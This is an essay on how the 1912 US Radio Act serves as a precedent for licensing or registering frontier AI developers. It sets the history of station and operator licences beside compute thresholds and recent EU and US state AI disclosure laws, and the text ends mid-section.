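# The Radio Act of 1912 as a Precedent for Licensing Frontier AI Developers

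## Unregulated radio and the passing of the 1912 Act

The Radio Act of 1912 was the first United States law to require licences for radio stations and for the people who operated them. President William Howard Taft signed it on 13 August 1912, it took effect four months later, and Congress replaced it in 1927. Before the Act, anyone could put up a transmitter and send whatever they liked. Some people now propose that governments license the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. The Act is an early American example of this kind of law, because Congress imposed a licence on a new technology while it was still changing fast and few legislators understood it.

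### Waves, sparks and computing power

A transmitter drives an electric current back and forth in an aerial, sending out a wave that travels at the speed of light. Wavelength is the distance from one crest to the next, and frequency is the number of crests that pass a point each second. Because the speed never changes, frequency in kilohertz (thousands of crests a second) is about 300,000 divided by wavelength in metres. The 600-metre wave that ships used in 1912 is 500 kHz, and 300 metres is 1,000 kHz. A listener tunes a receiver to respond strongly to one frequency and weakly to the rest. If two stations within range use the same frequency, or frequencies close together, the listener hears both, and one transmission spoils the reception of the other, which is called interference.

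Operators of the day sent Morse code with spark transmitters, which made interference worse. Each spark discharged a capacitor across a gap and set off a current that swung back and forth in the circuit, then died away. A wave that dies away quickly has no single frequency, and its energy spreads into neighbouring ones. The U.S. Congress (1912) eventually limited this spread by setting a maximum "logarithmic decrement" of two-tenths, which meant that each swing had to keep at least 82 per cent of the height of the one before. Even at that limit, a station on 500 kHz put only about half its energy inside a band 32 kHz wide, more than three channels of present-day American AM broadcasting.

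For AI, the equipment is a large cluster of chips, and the quantity that matters is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training text, then multiplying the result by six. A model with 400 billion adjustable values trained on 15 trillion word fragments therefore requires about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers can limit duties to the largest projects by setting a compute threshold, often 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They intend these duties for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

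### Who was on the air

By the middle of 1904 the US Navy had twenty coastal stations and had fitted twenty-four ships with wireless, as people then called radio. Companies followed, and the largest, United Wireless, ran seventy stations by 1910 and exchanged messages with about 400 ships. Amateurs also went on the air, most of them boys and young men who built their own sets. By 1910 several thousand amateurs had powerful transmitters and many more had small spark coils, but no law gave any station priority over another.

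The retired naval captain Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes hearings at which Congressman Ernest Roberts listed cases of government radio operators disrupting commercial ones, commercial operators disrupting the government, and amateurs disrupting both. One of the best-documented quarrels was between a government cutter and a commercial operator. On 4 November 1909 the *McCulloch* was sending an official message when a United Wireless operator broke in and promised to drown it out. The crew asked for quiet because the message was urgent. The operator told them to wait until four o'clock, and the message got through at ten past four.

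The Navy wanted a law that put official messages first. According to *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas, 1987), it based this claim on its duty to defend the country, and the amateurs replied that it had done little to make wireless useful for defence. The amateurs had a point, since naval operators trained for two months and often had to ask for messages to be repeated. Lieutenant Stanford Hooper, whom the Navy sent to observe its use of wireless during target practice in 1911 and early 1912, reported that about a third of the operators "are not operators", and later recalled more personal messages than official ones. A lawyer for the National Electric Signaling Company, a commercial firm, complained that a navy yard had once delayed his clients' business by claiming priority for a message in which an officer's wife asked for her raincoat and rubbers.

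The Navy still had a serious case for regulation. Lieutenant Commander David Todd, who headed its radio division, pointed out in November 1911 that any private station could interfere with time signals, storm warnings and ice reports, and that a ship in trouble might fail to report its position because someone was relaying press dispatches along the coast. Todd wanted the Department of Commerce and Labor to license every station and set its hours, power and frequencies. He also thought the Navy should run all shore stations handling commercial messages to ships, which would have been much harder for the companies to accept.

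Amateurs regarded the air as a frontier they had settled themselves. Their clubs were new and their members were young. The Junior Wireless Club, which began in New York in January 1909 and later became the Radio Club of America, had members whose average age was about twelve. Douglas notes that amateurs had no objection to crowding the Navy onto a shared wavelength, but they did not accept this for other users.

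Most radio companies wanted no law. "All that we ask is to be let alone", the National Electric Signaling Company told Congress in 1910. The Marconi company's position changed over time. For years its representatives fought the international radio treaty of 1906, which obliged coastal stations to exchange messages with ships regardless of whose equipment the ships carried. The company's policy had been to communicate only with Marconi stations except in emergencies. By 1912 its American branch had bought out or driven out its main rivals, and interference from amateurs was costing it money. Douglas concludes that the company and Guglielmo Marconi both supported regulation, but Howeth lists the company among those that filed objections to the Senate's bill early that year. The two accounts are compatible if the company wanted the amateurs off its wavelengths but disliked particular clauses.

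### The ship law and the bills that failed

Congress acted first on safety at sea. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with the *Florida* in fog off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s wireless operator called for help on emergency batteries, and rescuers took off about 1,650 people from the two ships. The Wireless Ship Act of 24 June 1910 followed. From July 1911, ocean steamers carrying fifty or more people between ports at least 200 miles apart had to have a working radio with a range of 100 miles and a skilled operator. Radio companies could easily support the Act because it helped them sell equipment. But it made interference worse by putting more transmitters on the air without organising them.

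Two similar bills of 1910, the Greene bill in the House and the Depew bill in the Senate, tried to regulate radio, but neither became law. They would have licensed stations and operators, punished malicious interference, given priority to distress calls and official messages, and let the President regulate private stations by wavelength "or otherwise". The bills protected government stations but made no provision for amateurs, who took this to mean that they would be shut out. The House committee denied that this was its aim and said it wanted to police the boys operating stations. It compared the licence to the permit that most large cities required before a boy could carry a revolver. A revolver could hit at most one man, the committee argued, while an amateur could drown out the signals of a ship with hundreds aboard.

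Amateurs around the country sent letters, and the president of the Junior Wireless Club, who was in his early teens, went to Washington to testify. *The New York Times* and *Scientific American* also objected, but on the grounds that the bills gave one official far too much power over a subject he could not know. The Depew bill passed the Senate on 16 June 1910 and died in the House. Another bill, which the club also opposed, failed in 1911.

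Congressman Roberts instead proposed a seven-member board to write the rules, with three members from government departments, three from the companies and one scientist. Howeth thought it the most sensible proposal up to that time. Amateurs opposed this one too, because it gave them no seat.

In these debates, United Wireless raised an objection that received too little attention. The company asked whether the Secretary of Commerce and Labor would have any discretion over who got a licence. If not, the Secretary would have to license every applicant, and it was hard to see how that would reduce interference.

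### A treaty and a bill before the *Titanic*

American delegates had signed the 1906 Berlin convention, a treaty that called on each country to license its stations, but the Senate left it unratified for more than five years. In late 1911 the other members withdrew the United States' invitation to the next conference, in London. Arguments for ratification had failed, but the withdrawal prompted the Senate to take the treaty up again in February 1912 and ratify it on 3 April. The United States was then obliged to pass a law implementing the treaty.

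On 11 December 1911 Congressman Joshua Alexander, chairman of the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries, introduced a bill to regulate American radio as a whole, and Senator Knute Nelson introduced a similar one in the Senate. A federal catalogue for February 1912 already lists the hearings of Alexander's committee, *Radio communication, hearings on H. 15357, to regulate radio communication* (1912). That month the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback told his amateur readers not to panic. Gernsback (1912) doubted that the bill would pass, noted that it covered only communication between states, and suggested that the law limit amateurs' power and wavelength instead of suppressing them.

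A Senate subcommittee decided that the bills before it gave too much power to government departments and too many privileges to military stations. It had the departments draft a substitute and held hearings that Howeth describes as amiable. The only amateur organisation to send a representative, the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania, asked for minor changes and promised to support proper controls. Howeth states that the subcommittee reported its bill before the *Titanic* sank.

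### What the *Titanic* changed

The *Titanic* struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours, killing more than 1,500 people. A story that amateur radio operators interfered with communications has been attached to the disaster ever since. The First Amendment Encyclopedia states that amateurs along the East Coast filled the air with noise, preventing the prompt relay of the distress signal. National Geographic says they made it difficult for the ship to communicate.

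The records of the two official inquiries do not support this. The British Wreck Commissioner found that several steamships and the station at Cape Race, Newfoundland, heard the first distress call at 12.15 a.m. The *Carpathia*, 58 miles away, heard the next one, which gave the corrected position, and answered that it was coming. Its operator, Harold Cottam, told the U.S. Senate inquiry that he had stayed in regular communication with the *Titanic* until its last message, which reported water rising in the engine room. Marconi had good reason to complain about amateurs, but he told the same inquiry that his impression, which he admitted was second-hand, was of slight interference near New York and practically none farther out.

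Tired or sleeping operators did far more harm. The *Californian* was less than twenty miles from the *Titanic*, but its only operator had gone to bed after a sixteen-hour day. Earlier that evening he had tried to pass on an ice warning, but was cut off by the *Titanic*'s operator, Jack Phillips, who was working through a backlog of passengers' private telegrams. In *Titanic*, a note on that night's wireless traffic, Lee (2012) blames the Marconi company and the ship's owners for overloading operators with such messages, and the Marconi company for failing to train its operators to put safety first. The *Carpathia* heard the distress call only because its operator, Cottam, was still up. There had been a warning five months earlier, when the steamer *Prinz Joachim* hit a reef in the Bahamas before dawn and six shore stations, but no ships, answered its call.

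After the *Titanic* sank, stations all along the coast began asking questions at once, and the interference garbled the news. One false report said the ship was under tow to Halifax with everyone safe. The press accused amateurs of inventing it. Captain Haddock of the *Olympic*, the *Titanic*'s sister ship, said someone had combined a question about whether all the passengers were safe with another ship's message about towing an oil tank to Halifax, and the Halifax station tended to confirm this. Haddock suspected amateurs "or otherwise unskilled operators", but nobody ever established who was responsible. The New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912) reported that the ship's owners complained about the number of wireless companies breaking in, as well as about amateurs. In *The Book of Radio*, Taussig (1922) remembered the amateurs of New York keeping almost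 complete silence on the night of 15 April so that they could copy the names of survivors through the static. Taussig was listening in that night but wrote ten years later, so hindsight may have made the account more favourable to the amateurs.

Interference, some of it probably from amateurs, seems to have confused the news for days afterwards, but there is no good evidence that it delayed the distress call or the rescue.

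Howeth denies that the sinking of the *Titanic* was the compelling reason for the Act, and the dates support him. Even the White House conference on regulation held the day after the sinking had been scheduled for some time. But a bill in committee might never become law, as the Depew bill had shown, and Douglas argues that Congress would not have passed a comprehensive law until interference affected people who barely knew that radio existed. The treaty had already made some law necessary, but the disaster made it urgent and left the amateurs with very little support. In its report at the end of May, the U.S. Senate committee that investigated the sinking asked for legislation "to prevent interference by amateurs" and urged the early passage of S. 6412, which the Senate had already approved.

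S. 6412 became the Radio Act, which is dated 13 August 1912. Some amateur histories wrongly say Taft signed it on 17 May, but the committee was still asking for its passage after that date. Congress dealt with the sleeping operators in a separate law, an amendment to the Wireless Ship Act that Taft signed on 23 July. The amendment required two operators, a continuous watch and an auxiliary power supply.

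### What the Act contained

The U.S. Congress's *An Act To regulate radio communication* (1912) has eleven short sections. It required anyone whose signals crossed a state line, or interfered with signals from outside the state, to have a station licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The licence recorded the station's owner, location and purpose, and was "revocable for cause". Only U.S. citizens and American companies could hold one, and government stations did not need one. A licensed operator had to be in charge of the apparatus whenever it was in use.

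The Act itself set out nineteen regulations. They divided the wavelengths between the government and everyone else, kept most amateurs to 200 metres and below, gave distress calls absolute priority, and required all stations to use no more power than they needed. Customs collectors and other federal officers were to enforce them. The Secretary could waive any regulation where no interference would result, and could give experimenters temporary licences to use any power or wavelength. Malicious interference carried a fine of up to $500 or a year in prison, and a false distress call up to $2,500 or five years. The President could close any station or take it over in war, public peril or disaster, with compensation to the owner.

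John Bottomley of the American Marconi Company said in 1912 that the "greatest care" had been taken to ensure that no bill harmful to the company's work would pass. Douglas finds no other evidence that the company shaped the Act, though the Act plainly did not hurt the company.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licences and enforce safety standards. When a senator asked where to set the threshold, Altman said the amount of compute would be the easiest measure, though perhaps not the best. Few radio companies in 1910 would have asked to be licensed. United Wireless asked Congress that year what a licence would prevent if every applicant had to be given one, and the same question applies to Altman's agency.

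## The station licence as a register, and what a register of AI training would record

The 1912 Act gave the Secretary of Commerce and Labor very little discretion over who got a licence, the weakness United Wireless had pointed to in 1910. Anyone who met the Act's conditions had a right to a station licence, so in law the system was a form of registration in which owners had to join a list and supply certain facts. New York and Illinois have now passed AI laws that work in much the same way, though their lists record different things.

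### Who needed a licence

Section 1 of the Act required an owner to have a licence if the station did business across state lines or with other countries, was aboard an American ship in that trade, sent signals that had an effect outside its own state, or would interfere with someone in the state who was receiving messages from outside. Under the last condition, even a transmitter too weak to reach the border needed a licence if it could drown out a ship calling the coast.

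These limits came from the Constitution. *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), a D.C. Circuit ruling on a refused licence, reprints part of the House committee's report on the bill. The committee explained that section 1 kept the law within the commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states and with foreign countries. The Act did not cover a station whose signals stayed inside one state and did not interfere with reception of signals from another.

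Government stations needed no licence either, but the U.S. Congress still wanted people to know about them. It required each one to have its own call letters, which the Department of Commerce and Labor published in its list of American radio stations. Foreign ships in American waters had to obey the operating rules but did not need an American licence.

Receivers were exempt too. The Act does not name them, but the Department of Commerce and Labor stated in its *Regulations Governing Radio Communication* (1912), issued on 28 September, that the law did not apply to apparatus that "merely receives radiograms". This was a sensible reading of a law about interference, since a set that only receives does not cause any.

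Anyone else who transmitted without a licence committed a crime. A court could fine the owner up to $500 and confiscate the apparatus, and anyone who knowingly helped was liable to the same fine.

### What the licence recorded

Section 2 limited station licences to citizens of the United States or Puerto Rico and companies incorporated there. Each licence had to state the station's owner, location and purpose, the wavelengths it could use and the hours it could work. It also had to contain enough technical detail for an official to estimate the station's range.

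Each licence covered one station, and an owner who moved the apparatus to another station could not transfer the licence with it. United Wireless, with its seventy stations, would have needed seventy licences. The register was therefore a list of transmitters in known places, and the owner was one of the details recorded for each.

Stations already on the air also had to apply for a licence. If the owner could prove that a station had been working on 13 August 1912, the licence had to record that fact. The date mattered to owners because Congress barred shore stations from doing commercial business within fifteen nautical miles of certain naval and military stations, among them Arlington, Key West and San Diego, but exempted those already operating when the Act passed.

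The Department then added its own categories. It sorted ships into three classes and land stations into eight, ranging from stations open to general public business to high-powered ones that worked across oceans. It admitted that it had little time and limited means before the Act took effect in December. Coast stations would come before inland ones, because the main purpose of the rules was safety and efficiency at sea.

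### Why the licence was in law a register

The House committee said that section 1 gave the Secretary no discretion over issuing licences. It called the system "an enumeration of the wireless stations of the United States" and of American ships, and compared it to the way the government already documented more than 25,000 merchant vessels. A ship's documents establish its owner and nationality, and the government does not use them to decide whether the country needs another ship. The Department put its Bureau of Navigation in charge of radio and told officials to handle radio violations as they handled breaches of the navigation laws.

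The chairman of the commerce committee likewise told the Senate that it was "compulsory" for the Secretary to issue a licence on application.

The Secretary nonetheless asked for the Attorney General's opinion, which came on 24 October 1912, seven weeks before the Act took effect. The Attorney General found nothing in the wording, subject or general scope of the law to suggest that Congress had meant to leave licensing to the Secretary's judgement. Congress had written the operating rules and the penalties for breaking them into the Act itself. The Secretary could act only as the Act provided and had "no general regulative power".

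I think this reading is right about refusals. The Act sets conditions for holding a licence and grounds for losing one, but no grounds for denying one to a qualified applicant. The contents of the licence are harder to settle. Each licence had to state the wavelengths "authorized for use by the station for the prevention of interference", which implies that somebody chose them with interference in mind. An official who could choose the wavelength but not refuse the licence would have trouble once the good wavelengths ran out, which they did within ten years.

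The Secretary had discretion over exceptions. The Secretary could grant waivers and experimental licences, and could allow particular amateurs to exceed the usual limits. The Department announced that it would refuse this last permission to amateurs with less than two years' experience, and that others would have to show a probable benefit to radio or to commerce "apart from individual amusement". So the Act combined a register for ordinary stations with a small number of discretionary licences for unusual ones.

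### What the "station" would be in AI

A radio station in 1912 was one set of apparatus in one place, usually with one owner. It produced the signals Congress wanted to control, so it was the obvious thing to license. In AI, one company may own the chips, another may train the model on them, and thousands of others may use the model.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), the RAND policy analyst Gregory Smith describes three stages that a government could license: setting up a computing cluster, training a model on it, and deploying the model. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which it allows training, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model in an approved data centre and another to release it to customers. Smith also describes simpler designs, such as a single licence before development starts, or a deployment licence that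 depends on how safely the developer trained the model.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, proposes a slightly different set of licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Businesses building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the business had significantly increased the model's capabilities.

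The cluster looks most like a radio station because it stays in one place, has an owner, and draws a great deal of electricity. A list of clusters would show officials where large training runs could happen, but not which ones had happened, because the same chips may be used to train a model in March and to answer customers' questions in June. How fast a cluster must be to belong on the list is also debatable. A data centre at exactly ControlAI's threshold would take a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations. A threshold this low makes sense if a developer might split a run across many small sites, but it would also list many data centres that never train a large model.

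The training run is a better unit for tracking what a developer has built, since it has a beginning, an end and a measurable size. Deployment is the easiest stage to observe because a company can hardly sell a model in secret, but Smith points out that waiting until deployment is too late for some risks. If a cluster has poor security, a foreign government could steal the model during training.

To do what the 1912 register did, a register of AI training would probably need an entry for each large training run, linked to the clusters used and the company responsible. So far, American legislators have mostly chosen to list companies rather than runs.

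### Disclosure duties at the end of 2026

The first American reporting rule based on training compute came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in less than twelve days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Illinois law uses the same threshold for models, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

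The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly treats AI as a product whose manufacturer declares that it meets the rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center observes that general-purpose AI does not fit this approach and that the Act treats it separately. As adopted, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer may try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models, so the European register records models rather than companies.

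California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share most of their definitions. Governor Newsom signed California's in September 2025. The final version of New York's followed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). In all three states, a "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

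| Law | Trigger | When duties begin | Official list | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Models | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | None | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
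| New York | Same as California | January 2027 | Companies | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Same as California | Filing from January 2027; risk plans and outside audits from January 2028 | Companies | 72 hours | Same as New York |

California's law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to register. They publish documents on their own websites and send some reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to keep a list of developers.

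The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further and forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the provision almost word for word, but gives the job to the state's emergency management agency and requires renewal every year instead of every two.

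The New York and Illinois provisions are the closest American counterparts to sections 1 and 2 of the Radio Act. Both forbid an activity to anyone who has not filed a statement, and neither gives the office grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement from a company that has paid its share of the costs. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) refers to New York's new "registration requirements", a term that fits the Illinois provision equally well. Neither legislature used the word "licence", although Congress used it in 1912 for something very similar.

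The penalty for failing to register is much weaker than it was for radio. Both states can charge a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The attorney general might be able to add a larger fine, because both laws also penalise a large developer that fails to transmit a required document. But neither state can confiscate a company's chips for failing to register, whereas a radio owner in 1912 could lose the transmitter.

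### The AI register, field by field

New York and Illinois have copied the 1912 licence most thoroughly in recording who owns the developer. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company, or one with a publicly traded parent, must list only those who own at least 50 per cent. Many large public companies have no such owner and would list nobody. Neither state requires the developer to be American, although Congress required this of radio licensees.

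New York and Illinois ask for the locations of a company's headquarters and its offices in the state, but not where it trains its models. The 1912 licence gave the location of the transmitter itself, so an inspector could go there. The 2023 executive order would have given the federal government similar information about the largest clusters, but none of the three state laws replaces it. New York and Illinois could add the question without new legislation, since both let the filing office require more information.

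A register of AI training could easily copy the station licence's entry for purpose, but the entry would not be very useful. A radio station might exist to exchange messages with ships, and an official could tell if it was doing something else. Frontier developers have to publish the "intended uses" of each new model, but all three state laws define these models partly by their "generality of output", so a developer could truthfully answer that a model is for almost anything.

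A model's capabilities are the counterpart to a station's range. Officials in 1912 collected particulars from which they could estimate range themselves, rather than asking owners to certify it. Similarly, nobody can state a model's capabilities exactly before training, but a technical reader can make a rough estimate from the amount of compute, the size of the model and the training data. The European law requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers the compute used and the training time, and to give it to regulators on request. New York's list, by contrast, shows only that a company has passed 10^26 operations, whether by 1 per cent or a hundred times over. It would be more useful to record the actual number together with test results, which are needed because improving methods let developers get more from the same compute.

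Wavelength has no counterpart in AI training. Two companies can train models at the same time without interfering with each other, so an official has nothing to assign.

In place of a station's hours, the register would record the dates on which a training run began and ended. These dates matter because a radio owner needed the licence before transmitting, whereas a developer's public report on a model comes out with the model, perhaps months after training. The state laws partly close this gap by requiring large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the summaries are confidential, and they need not mention a run still in progress.

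California's definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, including one that started before the law. But a developer must publish a report only when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A model released before the law can stay in use without a report, and its developer does not have to prove the date, as radio owners had to.

A complete AI register would also need to list government projects. New York and Illinois count only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies as possible developers. New York also excludes universities doing academic research and Empire AI, its public research consortium. In 1912, Congress exempted government transmitters from licensing but included them in the published list of stations. I see no strong reason why an AI register could not list unclassified government models in the same way.

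### Triggers based on effects and on inputs

Congress based the radio licence requirement mainly on a station's effects. A station with a transmitter of any size needed a licence if its signals crossed a state line or interfered with the reception of signals from outside the state. This rule addressed the harm Congress was worried about and stayed within its powers.

An owner could not always tell whether the law applied, because a station's range varied with power, the aerial and conditions. The Department invited owners who were unsure to write to the Commissioner of Navigation with the facts, and warned that officials might have to inspect some stations before classifying them as coastal or inland. When Congress wanted a limit that people could check themselves, it limited an input, the power supplied to the transformer. Hobbyists could use no more than one kilowatt, or half a kilowatt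 within five nautical miles of a naval or military station.

A compute threshold resembles the kilowatt limit. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. California's legislature clearly saw this as an advantage. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would do badly on the first criterion because, as Smith notes, even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after deployment.

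The three states add the compute for the original run to the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 afterwards has passed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. To meet the definition of a developer in California and New York, a person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A small firm that lightly adjusts somebody else's enormous model should therefore fall outside the definition.

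The main objection to an input trigger is that it only approximates what legislators care about. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on compute and the cost of training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics feared such a threshold would eventually catch routine projects while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities more efficiently. Revising the number quickly would partly address this, but legislators can also combine the input trigger with one based on effects. The European Commission can add a model below 10^25 operations to its list based on other evidence, such as test results and how many businesses use the model. I think this is the better design, because the number gives most developers a clear answer and the Commission can still deal with exceptions.

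The state laws do use effects for some purposes. They define catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must assess this risk and report incidents in which harm occurs. But a model that poses this risk brings its developer under the law only if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

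The model with 400 billion adjustable values described earlier, trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, falls between the European and American thresholds. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission if it offered the model in Europe, but the model would trigger no duties under the three state laws.

Congress also exempted any station whose signals stayed inside one state. New York's law, by contrast, applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A model available over the internet operates everywhere, so AI has almost no equivalent of the purely local station. A developer may therefore have to register separately in each state that creates a list, much as radio owners would have had to if Congress had left registration to the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation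 of frontier AI, so it may also challenge these lists.

Revenue is the least convincing part of the state trigger. It is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A company with wealthy investors and few customers could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents, but with revenue below $500 million it would file no disclosure statement and appear on neither state's list. Congress made no such allowance in 1912, when a schoolboy whose spark coil could be heard in the next state needed a station licence just as the Marconi company did.

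## Amateur licences and rules for small AI developers

The Radio Act of 1912 required separate licences for the transmitter and the person working it. The owner held the station licence, and whoever took charge of the apparatus held the operator licence, so an amateur working alone at home needed both. Amateurs took an easier examination than professional operators but faced much tighter limits on what they could transmit. American AI laws, by contrast, do not cover most small developers.

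### The operator's examination

Section 3 of the Act required a licensed person to be in charge of a transmitter, or to supervise it, whenever it was in use. Operators who broke the regulations, or let an unlicensed helper break them, could lose their licences for up to a year. They also faced a $25 penalty, and the owner faced one of $100. Anyone who took charge of a station without a licence, or employed an unlicensed person to do so, risked a $100 fine or two months in prison.

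Professional operators had to pass a demanding test. The Department of Commerce's *Radio Communication Laws of the United States and the International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1914) required candidates for the first commercial grade to send and receive twenty words a minute in Morse code and score at least 75 out of 100 on seven written questions. Experience, the transmitter and the receiver counted for 20 points each, while circuit diagrams, batteries, motors and radio law counted for 10 each. A candidate could therefore reach 75 without earning any points for radio law.

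Amateurs had less to learn. For the first amateur grade, they had to understand their own apparatus, know the rules on interference and handle Morse at five words a minute. The Morse test was meant only to ensure that they could recognise distress calls and the official "keep-out" signals, since an amateur who could not read these might keep transmitting while a ship was calling for help.

The second amateur grade had the same requirements but no test. Inspectors could waive the examination for applicants who lived too far away and showed in writing that they were qualified and would obey the law. Inspectors examined these applicants when they were in the area, but did not make special trips. By July 1913 the Department of Commerce (formerly Commerce and Labor) was charging no fee for either licence. It gave operator licences to qualified people of any age, sex or nationality, so a foreigner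 could operate an American station, though foreigners could not own one.

### Limits on amateur stations

Congress did not use the word "amateur" in the Act. Regulation 15 applied to any private station that was neither doing genuine commercial business nor developing radio apparatus for commercial purposes. Such a station could use wavelengths of no more than 200 metres and power of no more than one kilowatt. Regulation 16 halved the power limit within five nautical miles of a naval or military station. These limits therefore applied to a hobbyist but not to a company doing the same experiment with equipment it hoped to sell.

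A 200-metre wave travels poorly along the ground. According to *Building the Broadcast Band* on earlyradiohistory.us, people considered it nearly useless, and it was far from the wavelengths amateurs had been using. By the early 1920s, many amateurs believed that officials had chosen it to get rid of them. In 1922, Jack Binns, who had been the *Republic*'s wireless operator in 1909, described the officials' reasoning as "Put 'em down below 200 meters, and they'll soon die out."

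The historian Thomas White, in *United States Early Radio History*, finds this story melodramatic because Gernsback, the amateurs' champion, had supported the 200-metre limit. In a February 1912 editorial, Gernsback proposed both that limit and the one-kilowatt cap, but he also asked for every wavelength above 1,000 metres, which Congress did not grant. Some naval officers had wanted no amateurs at all, so the Act looks more like a compromise than a plot against amateurs.

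Amateurs had one protection that commercial stations lacked. If a transmitter spread its energy too widely or sent out more than one wave, the government could not penalise the owner or operator until it had tested the set, given written notice of the fault and allowed time to adjust it. This was fair, because few hobbyists could measure such faults themselves. The protection did not cover the 200-metre wavelength limit. In January 1916 the Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* listed eight Los Angeles amateurs whom inspectors had caught exceeding that limit. The Secretary suspended the licences of four, fined three and let one off.

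Enforcement varied by place. Three months later the same bulletin carried a letter from the president of the Atlanta Radio Club, who admitted that many local amateurs used wavelengths above 200 metres but took care not to disturb anyone. The Department cared most about ships, which were far from Atlanta, and it praised the club's "spirit of cooperation".

The government issued 1,185 amateur licences in the first four months of 1913 and nearly 2,000 by the end of the year. By the end of June 1914 there were more than 5,000 licensed amateurs, though perhaps twice as many transmitters were in use. White's view that amateur radio grew steadily after licensing fits the later figures better than the often-repeated estimate that the Act cut the number of amateurs by as much as 88 per cent. Comparing the first 1,200 licences with 10,000 earlier stations gives roughly that estimate, but the comparison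 would be misleading because the Department dealt with ships and companies first, and amateurs could lawfully transmit while their applications were pending.

### Special and experimental licences

Amateurs who wanted to use wavelengths longer than 200 metres could apply for a special station licence. The Department asked for two years' experience, a probable benefit to radio or commerce, and an account of local radio traffic, especially with ships. Special stations on the coast needed an operator with at least a second-grade commercial licence, while inland ones needed only an amateur operator.

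After a flood in the Ohio Valley in early 1915, an inspector began organising a chain of amateur stations that could pass messages if the telegraph lines failed, and the Department of Commerce granted several special licences on the inspector's recommendation. The Department also agreed to license a limited number of inland members of the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), a new national association of amateurs, to use a wavelength of 425 metres. Inspectors were to give weight to the league's endorsement of an applicant. The Department warned that very few coastal amateurs would get such a licence, and that it could suspend or revoke the licence of any station that caused interference.

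Under a temporary experimental licence, the Secretary could let a station use any power and any wavelength for special tests, at hours and under conditions chosen to cause the least interference. Applicants had to state their technical qualifications and any results they had already produced, because the Department did not accept a mere wish to experiment as a reason. It pointed out that most experiments could be done within amateur limits or with an artificial antenna, a circuit that absorbs the transmitter's power instead of radiating it.

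Schools and universities also needed licences. The Department put technical and training schools in a separate class and set their licence terms according to the training they gave and local conditions.

### How amateurs showed what short waves could do

Congress had left the amateurs more room than the wavelengths suggest. The range from 200 metres down to 100 metres runs from 1,500 to 3,000 kHz, which is as wide as the range of all lower frequencies combined. Yet most amateurs crowded at 200 metres, the longest wave they could use, because engineers believed that longer waves travelled farther.

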